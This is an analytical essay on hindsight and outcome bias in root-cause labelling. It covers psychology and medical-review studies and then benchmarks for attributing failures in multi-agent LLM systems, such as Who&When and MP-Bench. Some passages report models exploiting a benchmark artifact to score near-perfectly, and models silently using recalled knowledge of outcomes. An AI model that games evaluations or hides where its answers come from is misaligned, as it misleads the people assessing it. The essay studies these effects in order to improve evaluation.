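These investigators disagreed, but they all knew how the event had ended. Psychologists have studied how such knowledge affects people's judgments for fifty years, and they distinguish two effects. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge that it was foreseeable. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly. Either bias can affect a root-cause label.

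### One war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) is a reprint of the 1975 paper that started this research. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage included facts that favored each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew the mountains, and the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. The passage stopped before the end of the war.

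One group of students read a passage and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same passage, but each also read in an added sentence that a different ending had happened. They then estimated how probable each ending was in light of the passage.

| Ending | Average estimate, ending unknown | Average estimate by students told of this ending |
|---|---|---|
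| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so three of the four groups had read a false outcome, yet they showed the same pattern. Fischhoff found the same effect with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who thought the reported outcome had happened rated it as more probable than others did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

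The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. In one class, the officers' slowly learned caution scored 5.78 among students who thought the British had won and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had. This result matters more for root-cause labels than the probabilities do, because the annotator's job is to decide which facts in a record mattered.

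These students may not have made a mistake, because an outcome is evidence of how likely it was and what caused it. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has already seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they also win the fifth, she should raise her estimate of their chances, say from two in four to three in five. She may also learn that the cold mattered more than she had thought.

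In his second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students the passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. He could compare their answers with those of the earlier students, who hadn't known the endings. The new students overshot by 9.2 points, almost as much as people who had no such instruction. A third set of students tried to guess what others had answered without knowing the ending, and overshot by 8.7 points. Even an honest annotator's claim that "anyone would have seen this coming" is therefore weak evidence that the failure was foreseeable.

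### How well the finding has held up

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations between those who knew the ending and those who didn't. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. The gap was only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, may not be independent of theirs, because both studies added a measure of depressive symptoms and report the null result in almost the same words.

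Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. That correlation is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews agree on the size of the effect.

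A gap of 0.39 means that if we pick one person who knows the outcome and one who doesn't at random, the first will give the higher estimate about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing the outcome had no effect. This effect is too small to make any single label useless. But the errors tend to be in the same direction, so adding more annotators who all know the outcome will not average them out.

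"Hindsight bias" also covers several effects that don't always go in the same direction. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of what they had expected shifted towards what happened, as usual, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards than they had before.

### The same care, a worse injury

*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested 112 practising anesthesiologists on their own specialty, whereas the students who read about Gurkhas had no expertise and nothing at stake. The researchers took 21 cases in which an anesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each anesthesiologist saw one version of a case and rated the care as appropriate, less than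 appropriate or impossible to judge, without knowing the study's purpose.

Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

In a real investigation, a reviewer can reasonably treat a bad outcome as grounds for suspicion, because a permanent injury makes it somewhat more likely that somebody did something wrong that the file doesn't mention. This defence is less convincing for a scenario that the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey devised in 1988, because it states the risk. A doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, and the reader learns how often the operation kills people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated the scenario. On a scale from −3 (a very bad decision) to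 3 (an excellent one), people gave the decision an average of 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when he died. The doctor whose patient died had made the better decision, since the risk of death was 2% in that version and 8% in the other. Most people presumably still thought his decision was defensible, because the average stayed positive.

Outcome bias can also make labels look more reliable. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) summarises a 1992 meeting where Frederick Cheney described a related study in which pairs of reviewers judged the same insurance claims. The reviewers agreed only slightly about temporary injuries and fairly well about permanent ones. Cheney's group attributed the difference to reviewers being more willing to fault the care when the injury is permanent, which makes two reviewers more likely to both fault it. If a benchmark's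 annotators agree most about the worst outages, the same bias could be the reason.

### Whether the patient would have lived

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans in hospitals each year. Such estimates rely on doctors who read a dead patient's records and judge whether better care would have prevented the death. In a 2001 paper subtitled *Preventability is in the eye of the reviewer*, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined how much that judgment depends on the doctor.

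Reviewers read the records of 111 patients who died in seven veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". This was in line with earlier studies. But in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error, most of the others who read the record disagreed.

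Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues later re-analysed the same deaths alongside 191 British ones in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016). They estimate that differences between the deaths accounted for only 23% of the variation in the American ratings and 27% in the British ratings. The rest came from the reviewers and noise. After correcting for this, they put the share of deaths that were probably or definitely preventable at under 1%.

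When something is rare, even careful reviewers mostly flag cases that aren't real examples of it, and this can produce the drop from 6% to under 1%. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deaths were truly preventable, and reviewers spot all ten but also wrongly flag 5% of the other 990. They will flag about 60 deaths, or 6%, and be wrong about five of every six.

Hayward and Hofer also asked whether the patient would have lived at least three more months, in good cognitive health, if the care had been optimal. An error can be a but-for cause of death in a patient who would have died a few days later anyway, and this question doesn't count such a death as preventable. After they also adjusted for disagreement between reviewers, the figure was about 0.5%. The estimate for the same 111 deaths is therefore 22.7%, 6% or 0.5%, depending on how sure the reviewer has to be and what counts as preventing a death.

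Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, found a similar drop in Ottawa. Four doctors rated each of 480 deaths, and the researchers classed 31 as possibly preventable. At least half of the reviewers thought the patient would have been alive three months later in only 5 of those 31 cases. The researchers name hindsight as a limitation, because every reviewer knew the patient had died and may have been tempted to blame an error that did no harm. The reviewers also had no files of patients who had survived the same errors.

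A critic in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suspected Hayward and Hofer's reviewers of the opposite slant. He argued that doctors by then resented the published figures on medical error and may have wanted to show that things were not so bad. He also pointed out that the reviewers' 6% was remarkably close to the 8% in an earlier study. Both points are fair, but they concern the average. Two groups of reviewers can flag a similar share of deaths without flagging the same ones, and scoring a diagnostic agent case by case depends on the individual verdicts.

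### Attempts to set the outcome aside

Telling people to ignore the outcome did little in Fischhoff's experiments. A more promising method is to ask for two judgments, one that uses knowledge of the outcome and one that sets it aside. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who already knew what had happened estimated its probability first with that knowledge and then as if without it. Their average estimate fell from 58.85% to 49.22%, about as low as foresight instructions produced in the experiment as a whole. Some of them may have lowered the number only because being asked again suggested that their answer should change. Even so, giving both judgments would take an annotator perhaps a minute.

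Another approach is to have people imagine how things could have gone otherwise. According to *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, the size of the bias depends on how easily the known outcome and its alternatives come to mind. Asking for one or two alternatives should therefore help more than asking for a long list, because someone who struggles to complete the list may conclude that other outcomes were never likely.

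The most dependable way to avoid this bias is to hide the outcome from the person judging the cause. Caplan and colleagues could measure the bias because they controlled which outcome each reviewer saw. Benchmark developers can also control whether annotators see the outcome, but most give them the full record of a failure, and some add the evaluator's verdict.

### Language models judging in hindsight

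Replacing the human annotator with a language model doesn't solve the problem. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 replication of a study on legal responsibility in which models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. The paper's own experiment examines the "lesson" that an AI agent writes for itself after a task, which is similar to a post-mortem.

Each of the 256 invented tasks offered two tools, and a log of hundreds of runs showed which was more reliable. In the key condition, the previous run had used the better tool, which had failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and picked a tool for the next run. The better tool was still the right choice, because one more failure hardly changes a record of hundreds of runs.

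Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had the lesson and 0.4% of the time when they had an irrelevant note. The lesson added no evidence to what was already in the log. The effect was much larger when the log didn't state that failures were independent. Avoiding a tool that recently failed is partly defensible in that case, since the failure might mean that the tool had developed a fault. Bad luck clearly affected the fresh sessions' choices through the lesson in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but had little or no such effect in the five from Anthropic and OpenAI.

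Nakayashiki tried two remedies. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand cut the rate of bad choices to 7.5%. A different instruction, used after both successes and failures, allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change and cut the rate to 3.1%. The second result is relevant to the design of incident forms, because a compulsory "root cause" box also implies that there is something to correct.

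LLM judges also have trouble ignoring information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing a judge an earlier score influences the score it gives. On the one numerical task where the researchers tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. A model can also have learned the outcome in training, even if the task doesn't mention it. *HindsightBench* (2026) audits 15 models for using knowledge of later events, without saying so, when they reason about a past date. An agent asked to diagnose a famous outage may be recalling the published post-mortem rather than working out the cause.

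Hindsight can also get into the evidence itself. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, studied tests for medical diagnostic agents, which developers often build by rewriting hospital records from after the diagnosis. Four language models read different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses:

| What the model read | Correct diagnoses |
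|---|---|
| Information from triage and the patient's earlier history | 25.4% |
| A benchmark-style summary, written from the later record | 39.7% |
| The history in the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The summaries had already passed a filter meant to catch any that gave away the diagnosis. Deleting all the diagnostic terms from every version lowered the scores a little but left the gap as wide as before. Clues remained, such as "melena", the black stools that point to bleeding in the gut. Hindsight doesn't explain the whole gap, because the triage record leaves out much of what patients told the doctor on arrival, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on its effect. In a separate test with interactive agents, the later text raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking. A benchmark with this flaw may still show which agent is better while exaggerating how good they all are.

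The same could easily happen with software failures. An engineer who writes up the online shop's outage will attach the graph of database connections and leave out the forty graphs that turned out not to matter. An agent that reads her file gets a good part of the diagnosis from her choice of graph.

### What produced the failure, and what somebody should have noticed

A label can record either what produced the failure or what somebody should have noticed or done, given what they could see at the time.

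For the first question, the outcome is legitimate evidence. Nobody could know that the shop's connection limit mattered without knowing that the database started refusing connections at 200, or that the failover script mattered without knowing that it crashed. Hiding the outcome from an annotator would only make her worse at finding causes.

For the second question, knowing the outcome mostly distorts the judgment. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review of hindsight research, write that people who know how an event ended cannot recapture the uncertainty that came before it, so they judge badly when they need to understand how the event looked at the time. To an annotator who knows about the outage, silencing the alert looks reckless. But the engineer who silenced it had watched the nightly backups set it off again and again, with the shop still up every morning. Whether she acted reasonably depends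 on those nights, which the outage file doesn't cover. Fischhoff's students judged how likely something had looked, and Caplan's anesthesiologists judged how good the care had been. Both are questions of this second kind, so the measured distortions apply mainly to such questions.

Knowing the outcome also affects answers to the first question to some extent. The students judged the relevance of facts differently depending on the ending, and models in Nakayashiki's experiment produced a lesson from bad luck. Someone who knows only what happened will also find it hard to judge what would have happened otherwise. These errors are easier to correct, though, because evidence about the system can contradict them. An engineer can restore the old cache and test whether the database copes, but no such test can establish what a tired colleague should have suspected at 9:40 that morning.

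The two questions need different tests. If the label identifies what caused the failure, the agent should get the whole record, because the annotator needed it too. An agent meant to help during an incident should see only what existed at the moment of decision, and its label should come from people who saw the same truncated record and were free to answer "nothing worth acting on yet". A label written afterwards would penalise the agent for not knowing what happened later.

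Training on those labels could do more damage, because every cache change in a collection of outage reports comes shortly before an outage. They leave out the hundreds of cache changes that did no harm, so an agent trained only on these reports will learn to raise the alarm at every cache change. It also needs records of days when the same signals appeared and nothing broke, so that it can learn which warnings deserve attention.

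## Who&When: one responsible agent and one decisive step

Developers often build AI systems as teams of agents, in which one language model plans, another browses the web and a third writes code. When a team fails, somebody has to read the record of the run and identify the agent and the step responsible, a task called *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can do this task. Several later benchmarks follow its design.

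Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of real-world questions that take some searching to answer. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs last at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and last up to 130 steps. Its Orchestrator agent makes the plan and instructs the other agents, such as WebSurfer, which operates a browser, and FileSurfer, which opens documents. For each run, human annotators named one responsible agent and one decisive step, and gave their reason in plain language.

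### The definition and its tie-break

A *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of a run, and a *decisive error* is a mistake in it whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. To decide whether agent i's mistake at step t was decisive, Zhang and colleagues set out a thought experiment:

1. Keep every step before t as it was.
2. Replace the mistaken action at t with a correct one.
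3. Adjust the actions after t "accordingly to ensure correctness".
4. See whether the new trajectory succeeds.

In symbols, Z is 1 for a trajectory that fails and 0 for one that succeeds:

(i, t) is decisive if Z(original) = 1 and Z(corrected at t) = 0

label = the decisive (i, t) with the smallest t

The first line applies the but-for test to single steps. The test can pick out several causes, so the second line selects one of them.

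Suppose a team of agents has to find out how many paintings a museum bought in 2019. At step 3, the search agent opens the 2018 annual report by mistake. At step 9, a checking agent approves the answer without comparing the years. Both errors are decisive, because the team would have answered correctly if the search agent had opened the right report or if a careful check had sent the team back for it. The rule picks step 3 because it came first. A developer might reasonably prefer step 9, since a working check would also catch other mistakes.

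Treating the earliest error as the most important one is a convention, and other benchmarks use other rules. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the label in TraceElephant, a benchmark that came after Who&When, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. For the museum question, that point is step 9. Who&When and TraceElephant would therefore label this run differently even if their annotators agreed on everything that happened in it.

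The third step of the thought experiment is also harder than it looks. If every later action is assumed to be correct, fixing the first mistake always rescues the run, as long as the task is possible, because no mistakes remain. The earliest decisive error is then just the first mistake, even if the agents soon repaired it. Letting the agents continue as they really would have after the correction is a more useful test, but nobody can work out the result by reading. The agents might make a new mistake, and because language models choose their words partly at random, they might succeed in one re-run and fail in the next.

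The annotators worked by reading each agent's reasoning, and sometimes visited the websites it had used to see whether the missing information was there. Zhang and colleagues do not describe re-running trajectories with the errors corrected. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later wanted to restart such runs partway through for *DoVer*, they found that the published logs did not contain enough information to do so.

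Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that researchers define causes by what would have happened after a change, yet take their labels from transcripts. They argue that a reader of a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. This is a little too strong, because anyone can follow the wrong figure from the 2018 report into the museum answer. But the reader can't see what the team would have done with the right report.

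Under one strict version of the definition, the decisive step is the one that makes success impossible, but failed runs often have no such step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines 596 failures in simulated airline and retail tasks. After each step, a program checked whether the right remaining actions could still complete the task. Only 66 of the runs had a step that made success impossible, 36% of the airline failures and 2% of the retail ones. The other 530 had none, presumably because the agent could still have done what was needed but never did. An annotator who must name a decisive step in those runs has to use some other criterion.

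### Three annotators and one answer

Three experts on AI agents labelled the Who&When runs in three rounds. In the first, they divided the runs so that one person labelled each, and marked every label as certain or uncertain. In the second, they discussed the uncertain labels until everybody agreed, instead of taking a majority vote. In the third, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any problems and relabelled where necessary. The work took 84 hours, nearly half an hour per run.

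Between 15% and 30% of each annotator's labels were uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report these figures as evidence that the task is hard, and they say that the severity of a mistake can be subjective. They also write that they aimed to get to "the actual ground truth" by reaching consensus.

The hospital reviewers who discussed their cases in pairs showed that consensus is weaker evidence than independent agreement. Who&When never had two people label all the runs independently, so nobody can calculate a kappa for it. In the third round, the checker could see the label a colleague had already chosen, and accepting a plausible answer is easier than arriving at the same one alone.

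Later papers adopted the procedure anyway. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces TraceElephant, describes three annotators who divided the runs, flagged uncertain labels and discussed them until they had a consistent standard. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is an exception, built on the premise that annotators may reasonably disagree.

The written guideline for the Who&When annotators also differs from the formal definition. Annotators first chose the responsible agent, and were allowed to be somewhat subjective. If several agents had made mistakes, they chose the one that made the most serious mistake. They then labeled the first step at which that agent went wrong. For the museum question, an annotator who thinks the careless check was the worse mistake will label step 9, although the formal definition gives step 3. The guideline doesn't include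 checking whether a correction would have made the run succeed. Annotators also had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

### From 14% to nearly half

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to find the labelled agent and step. The model either read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time and stopped at the first error it detected, or narrowed the log down by repeatedly choosing which half contained the error.

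Reading the whole log was the best method for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was the best method for finding the decisive step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. Reading the whole log found the step in 8.7% of cases, which is worse than the 11.6% for random guessing, averaged in the same way.

Agent scores are higher than step scores partly because a run has few agents and many steps. In a later test on the Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9% (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026). A high agent score may mean only that the model tends to blame WebSurfer, the agent that the annotators also blamed most often.

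These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *LongRCA Bench*, five existing methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash find the labelled step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the Who&When runs, and a new method finds it in 41.8%. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), using Claude Opus 5, reports 55.2% on the short runs and 29.3% on the Magentic-One runs, which is about 47% overall.

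GPT-4o's early scores on Who&When were low partly because it miscounted the steps in the log. In 14% of the Magentic-One runs and 21% of the others, Ma and colleagues found that it named a step that did not exist. When they numbered the steps and changed nothing else, its accuracy rose from 6% to 21% on the Magentic-One runs and from 15% to 40% on the others.

### An audit of 29 labels

Accuracy was still low after this repair, so Ma and colleagues looked at the labels themselves. In December 2025 they published a review of 29 of the 30 Magentic-One runs on GAIA questions, leaving out one whose question was ambiguous. They judged 14 of the 29 labels doubtful, for three overlapping reasons:

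- In 9 cases the team had made several attempts at the task with different strategies, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error.
- In 5 cases the fault lay between two agents, for instance when one gave a bad instruction and the other carried it out badly.
- In 7 cases the auditors found no clear error at the labelled step.

They then compared how often two models matched the labels in each group. The last column below follows from the other two.

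| Model | 14 doubtful labels | 15 other labels | All 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% | 31% |

The older model scores slightly higher on all 29 runs, but GPT-5 is ahead by nine points on the runs whose labels the auditors accepted. Each model answered three times per run, so these leads are only three answers out of 87 and four out of 45, far too few to rank the models. But they show how doubtful labels could put two diagnostic agents in the wrong order.

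### Case 3

The third run in the Magentic-One set illustrates the auditors' point. The team of agents had to name the architects of a Chicago landmark, starting from a NASA Astronomy Picture of the Day from the first week of August 2015. The picture should have led them to the city of Marquette, then to the explorer it was named after, and then to the Marquette Building and its architects, Holabird & Roche, but they never got past the picture archive.

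| Steps | What the team tried | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0–38 | Scrolling through the archive | At step 32, WebSurfer did not scroll straight to the bottom as instructed |
| 39–65 | Using the archive's calendar | At steps 53–55, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a year that the calendar did not offer, and WebSurfer clicked something unrelated |
| 66–87 | Much the same as the first attempt | The team made no progress, but thought of working out the page's address from a pattern |
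| 88–92 | Working out the address | At step 92, a content filter caused an error in the language model and the run ended |

The label is WebSurfer, step 32. Ma and colleagues accept that this may have been an error. But the team might also have found the picture if the Orchestrator had given a sensible instruction at step 53, or after step 92 if the content filter had not intervened. All three are candidates for the decisive error, and we cannot tell from the log which correction would have rescued the run. A diagnostic agent that answers "Orchestrator, step 53" still scores zero because its answer does not match the label.

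When several errors are decisive, the benchmark labels the earliest one, and step 32 is the earliest of the three. This rule is a fair answer to the complaint about several attempts if step 32 was decisive.

Another problem with blaming WebSurfer is that it may have been unable to obey. Ma and colleagues studied other Magentic-One runs and found that WebSurfer had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page and could only scroll a little at a time. If this was also true in Case 3, the most useful diagnosis would be that WebSurfer needs a better scrolling tool, but a label made up of one agent and one step cannot include that.

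### How much the audit proves

The figure of 14 doubtful labels out of 29 is too high if one accepts the earliest-error rule. According to the auditors' case notes, 5 of the 14 are doubtful only because the team made several attempts, and the rule is supposed to settle those cases. That leaves 9 doubtful labels, including all 7 where the auditors saw no clear error. Even then, the rule sometimes counts against the label. In Case 47, the annotators chose step 51, where the team wrote faulty code, although at step 24 FileSurfer had already failed to unzip a file as instructed. The annotators may well have thought the faulty code was more serious, as the guideline allowed.

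The auditors' notes also suggest an inconsistency in the labels that the auditors do not discuss. In 5 of the 15 accepted cases, the labelled step is the one where a content filter caused an error. The same kind of error appears in 5 of the 7 cases where the auditors saw nothing clearly wrong at the labelled step, but in those 5 cases the annotators had chosen an earlier step. The annotators may have seen earlier mistakes that the auditors missed. If not, they gave different kinds of label to runs with the same visible fault.

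The difference in the models' accuracy is weaker evidence than the notes. Ma and colleagues infer that doubtful labels substantially lower the scores, but the sample is very small. GPT-5's results are roughly equivalent to matching 1 of the 14 doubtful labels and 8 of the 15 others. If doubtful labels were as easy to match as the others, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 70 times. GPT-4o's results are equivalent to about 3 of 14 and 7 of 15, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

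The doubtful cases may also just be harder. Runs with several attempts are long, and Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy falls towards zero in the longest logs. Five of the 15 accepted labels are content-filter errors, which are easy to spot. If GPT-4o found all five every time, it was right only 17% of the time on the other 10, lower than its score on the doubtful labels. On the same assumption, GPT-5 scored 30% on those 10, well above its 7% on the doubtful labels.

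The auditors also had a reason to find fault. They were proposing DoVer, a rival method that changes a suspected step and continues the run, and bad labels were their main argument for it. They began to suspect the labels while comparing them with the models' answers, and they do not say that they hid those answers when they reviewed each case. A reviewer who knows that GPT-5 disagrees with a label will look at it more sceptically, and this alone could make the models appear to do worse on doubtful labels. (One sentence in their appendix even has the result backwards, with more agreement on the doubtful labels. The figures in the main text contradict it, so it is probably a slip.)

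None of this accounts for the 7 labels, about a quarter of the runs in the audit, where a second careful reading found no clear error. The auditors published a note on each case, so anyone can check them. These labels are a good reason to distrust small differences between scores on the Magentic-One runs. The audit did not cover the 126 short runs, which have less room for several attempts and probably have better labels.

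### Two successors

Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor, introduces errors on purpose instead of relying on an imagined correction. Its developers replay a run up to a chosen step, insert an instruction that makes the agent go wrong there, and let the run continue. This gave them 12,326 runs in which they know where they introduced the error.

Knowing where an error was inserted doesn't guarantee a good test, however. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two text-based systems in Who&When Pro that record the agents' reasoning. One of them, ALFAgent, plays a text game. A simple word-counting program that looked at each step in isolation found the error in all 311 ALFAgent runs, while GPT-4.1, reading the whole run, found it in 58.8%. In 310 of those runs, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error, as a side effect of how the developers had inserted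 it.

Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels learned to rely on that side effect. They scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error. Untrained models lost at most 9 points. No one could have told from the trained models' near-perfect scores that they had learned something of little use for diagnosis.

The other successor, *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses human labels again. It covers failures of search agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web over dozens of steps. Its benchmark contains 1,243 failed runs, each labeled with one critical step, one root cause from a list of six, and a suggested repair. The causes include never looking for the necessary evidence and trusting a source without checking it.

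The design improves on Who&When in two ways. First, annotators marked a range of acceptable steps around the critical one, averaging about four messages. With GPT-5.5, the SearchAuditor method hits the exact step in 45% of runs and the range in 59%, so a good part of its apparent error comes from missing by only a few messages. Second, the definition of the critical step is more modest. Correcting the step has to make the right answer attainable if the agent then searches competently, so annotators at least know what to assume about the rest of the run.

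But a single annotator labelled each run, and this time nobody measured whether a second person would have chosen the same step or cause. Liang and colleagues did check the language model that grades the repairs against a human, and report a kappa of 0.71 for individual grading decisions. Before the annotators labelled each run, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read it along with the correct answer and suggested where the error might be. The annotators could reject its suggestions, but the records average 73 messages, so a suggestion is likely to influence where a person looks.

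Liang and colleagues started with 1,674 failed runs and discarded 431 for any of five reasons. One was that a run contained several independent errors of similar weight, so no single step could count as critical. Discarding these runs makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it also removes the failures that would show where the one-cause format doesn't work. The online shop's outage, with its four necessary factors, would probably be removed. An agent trained only on the remaining runs will never see a failure like it, so its training won't teach it that a failure can have more than one root cause.

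## What expert annotators do when they label independently: MP-Bench and LongRCA

The Who&When annotators settled their doubts by discussion, so nobody knows how often they would have chosen the same step on their own. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured independent agreement by having several people label the same failed runs separately. LongRCA Bench then has experts resolve disagreements so that each run ends up with one label, while MP-Bench keeps the disagreements as part of the answer. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, had already criticised the usual machine-learning practice of treating variation between labellers as noise around a single true answer.

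### MP-Bench: flag every wrong step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* presents MP-Bench, which contains 289 runs from the same kinds of system as Who&When. Of these, 169 are runs of Magentic-One, averaging 33 steps, and 120 are runs of automatically assembled teams, averaging 8 steps. The researchers hired three AI engineers through the freelancing site Upwork after interviewing candidates and checking their work on test runs. Each engineer labelled all 289 runs alone, which took about 115 hours.

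The experts could flag as many steps as they liked, and for each one they wrote what was wrong and what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. So when one expert flags a step, another expert also flags it about 48% of the time.

These figures look low partly because they exclude every step that nobody flagged, on which the experts all agreed. There is also no obvious standard for judging them. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) simulates annotators who can give any number of labels, and warns against universal cut-offs for "good" and "poor" agreement, partly because the lowest possible score changes with the number of annotators.

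The MP-Bench paper attributes the disagreement to the experts' different ideas of how a team of agents should work. In its opening example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and flags a step where they start writing code. Another analyst thinks starting with code is fine and blames a different step.

### Scoring an agent against a ranking

MP-Bench sorts the flagged steps in each run by how many experts flagged them. A diagnostic agent analyses the run three times, and the researchers sort its answers in the same way. They then compare the two lists using *nDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure that comes from testing search engines. It gives points for each relevant item and counts them for less the further down the list they appear:

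DCG = sum over places i of (points at place i) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the agent's list / DCG of the best possible list

Take the question about the museum's paintings again. Suppose all three experts flag step 3, where the search agent opened the wrong year's report. Two flag step 9, where the checking agent approved the answer, and one flags step 6, where another agent copied the figure without looking at the year. A diagnostic agent puts step 9 first, then the harmless step 7, then step 3. If each expert's flag is worth one point, the calculation is:

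| Place | Weight | Experts' list | Agent's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Step 3 (3 points) | Step 9 (2 points) |
| 2 | 0.63 | Step 9 (2 points) | Step 7 (0 points) |
| 3 | 0.50 | Step 6 (1 point) | Step 3 (3 points) |
| Weighted total | | 4.76 | 3.50 |

The agent's nDCG is 3.50 / 4.76, or 0.74. An exact-match test with step 3 as its label would have given the agent's first choice zero. The agent gets 0.69 on a stricter version of nDCG, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 points to a step that n experts flagged and so makes unanimous steps count for much more.

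These are some of the results on the stricter version, counting the first five places:

| | Magentic-One runs | Short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

These models all date from 2025 and all beat chance, though o3-mini barely does on the short runs. The paper concludes that language models were capable of failure attribution all along, and that benchmarks like Who&When made them look bad by accepting only one answer.

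The results don't establish that, because nobody scored the same models on the same runs both ways. The improvement could come from the runs, the models or the more lenient measure. nDCG also doesn't penalize wrong steps listed after the right ones. Some of GPT-4o's misses on Who&When came from miscounting steps rather than from a difference of perspective.

The score of 0.44 is also hard to judge without knowing what one of the three experts would score against the other two. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) offers a way to find out by simulating human annotators and scoring them on whatever measure a benchmark uses.

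The paper also claims that a model's varying answers to the same question reflect different perspectives on the failure. Yet setting the randomness to zero hardly changed the scores of four of the five models tested. Over both kinds of run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.592 to 0.587 and GPT-5.1 stayed at 0.552. Only the small Qwen3-8B dropped clearly, from 0.455 to 0.389. For the stronger models, combining different ones helped more than randomness did. The best trio scored 0.50 on the Magentic-One runs, compared with 0.44 for the best single model.

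### Does a failure have no single cause?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* takes the experts' disagreement as evidence that failures often have no single root cause. The percentages can't support this conclusion, because experts could produce the same percentages even if they agreed completely about the main fault.

Suppose three experts all flag step 3 of a run, and each also flags one step that the others don't. Of the four flagged steps, one (25%) is unanimous and three (75%) have a single flag. Someone who saw only these percentages would think the experts agreed on very little.

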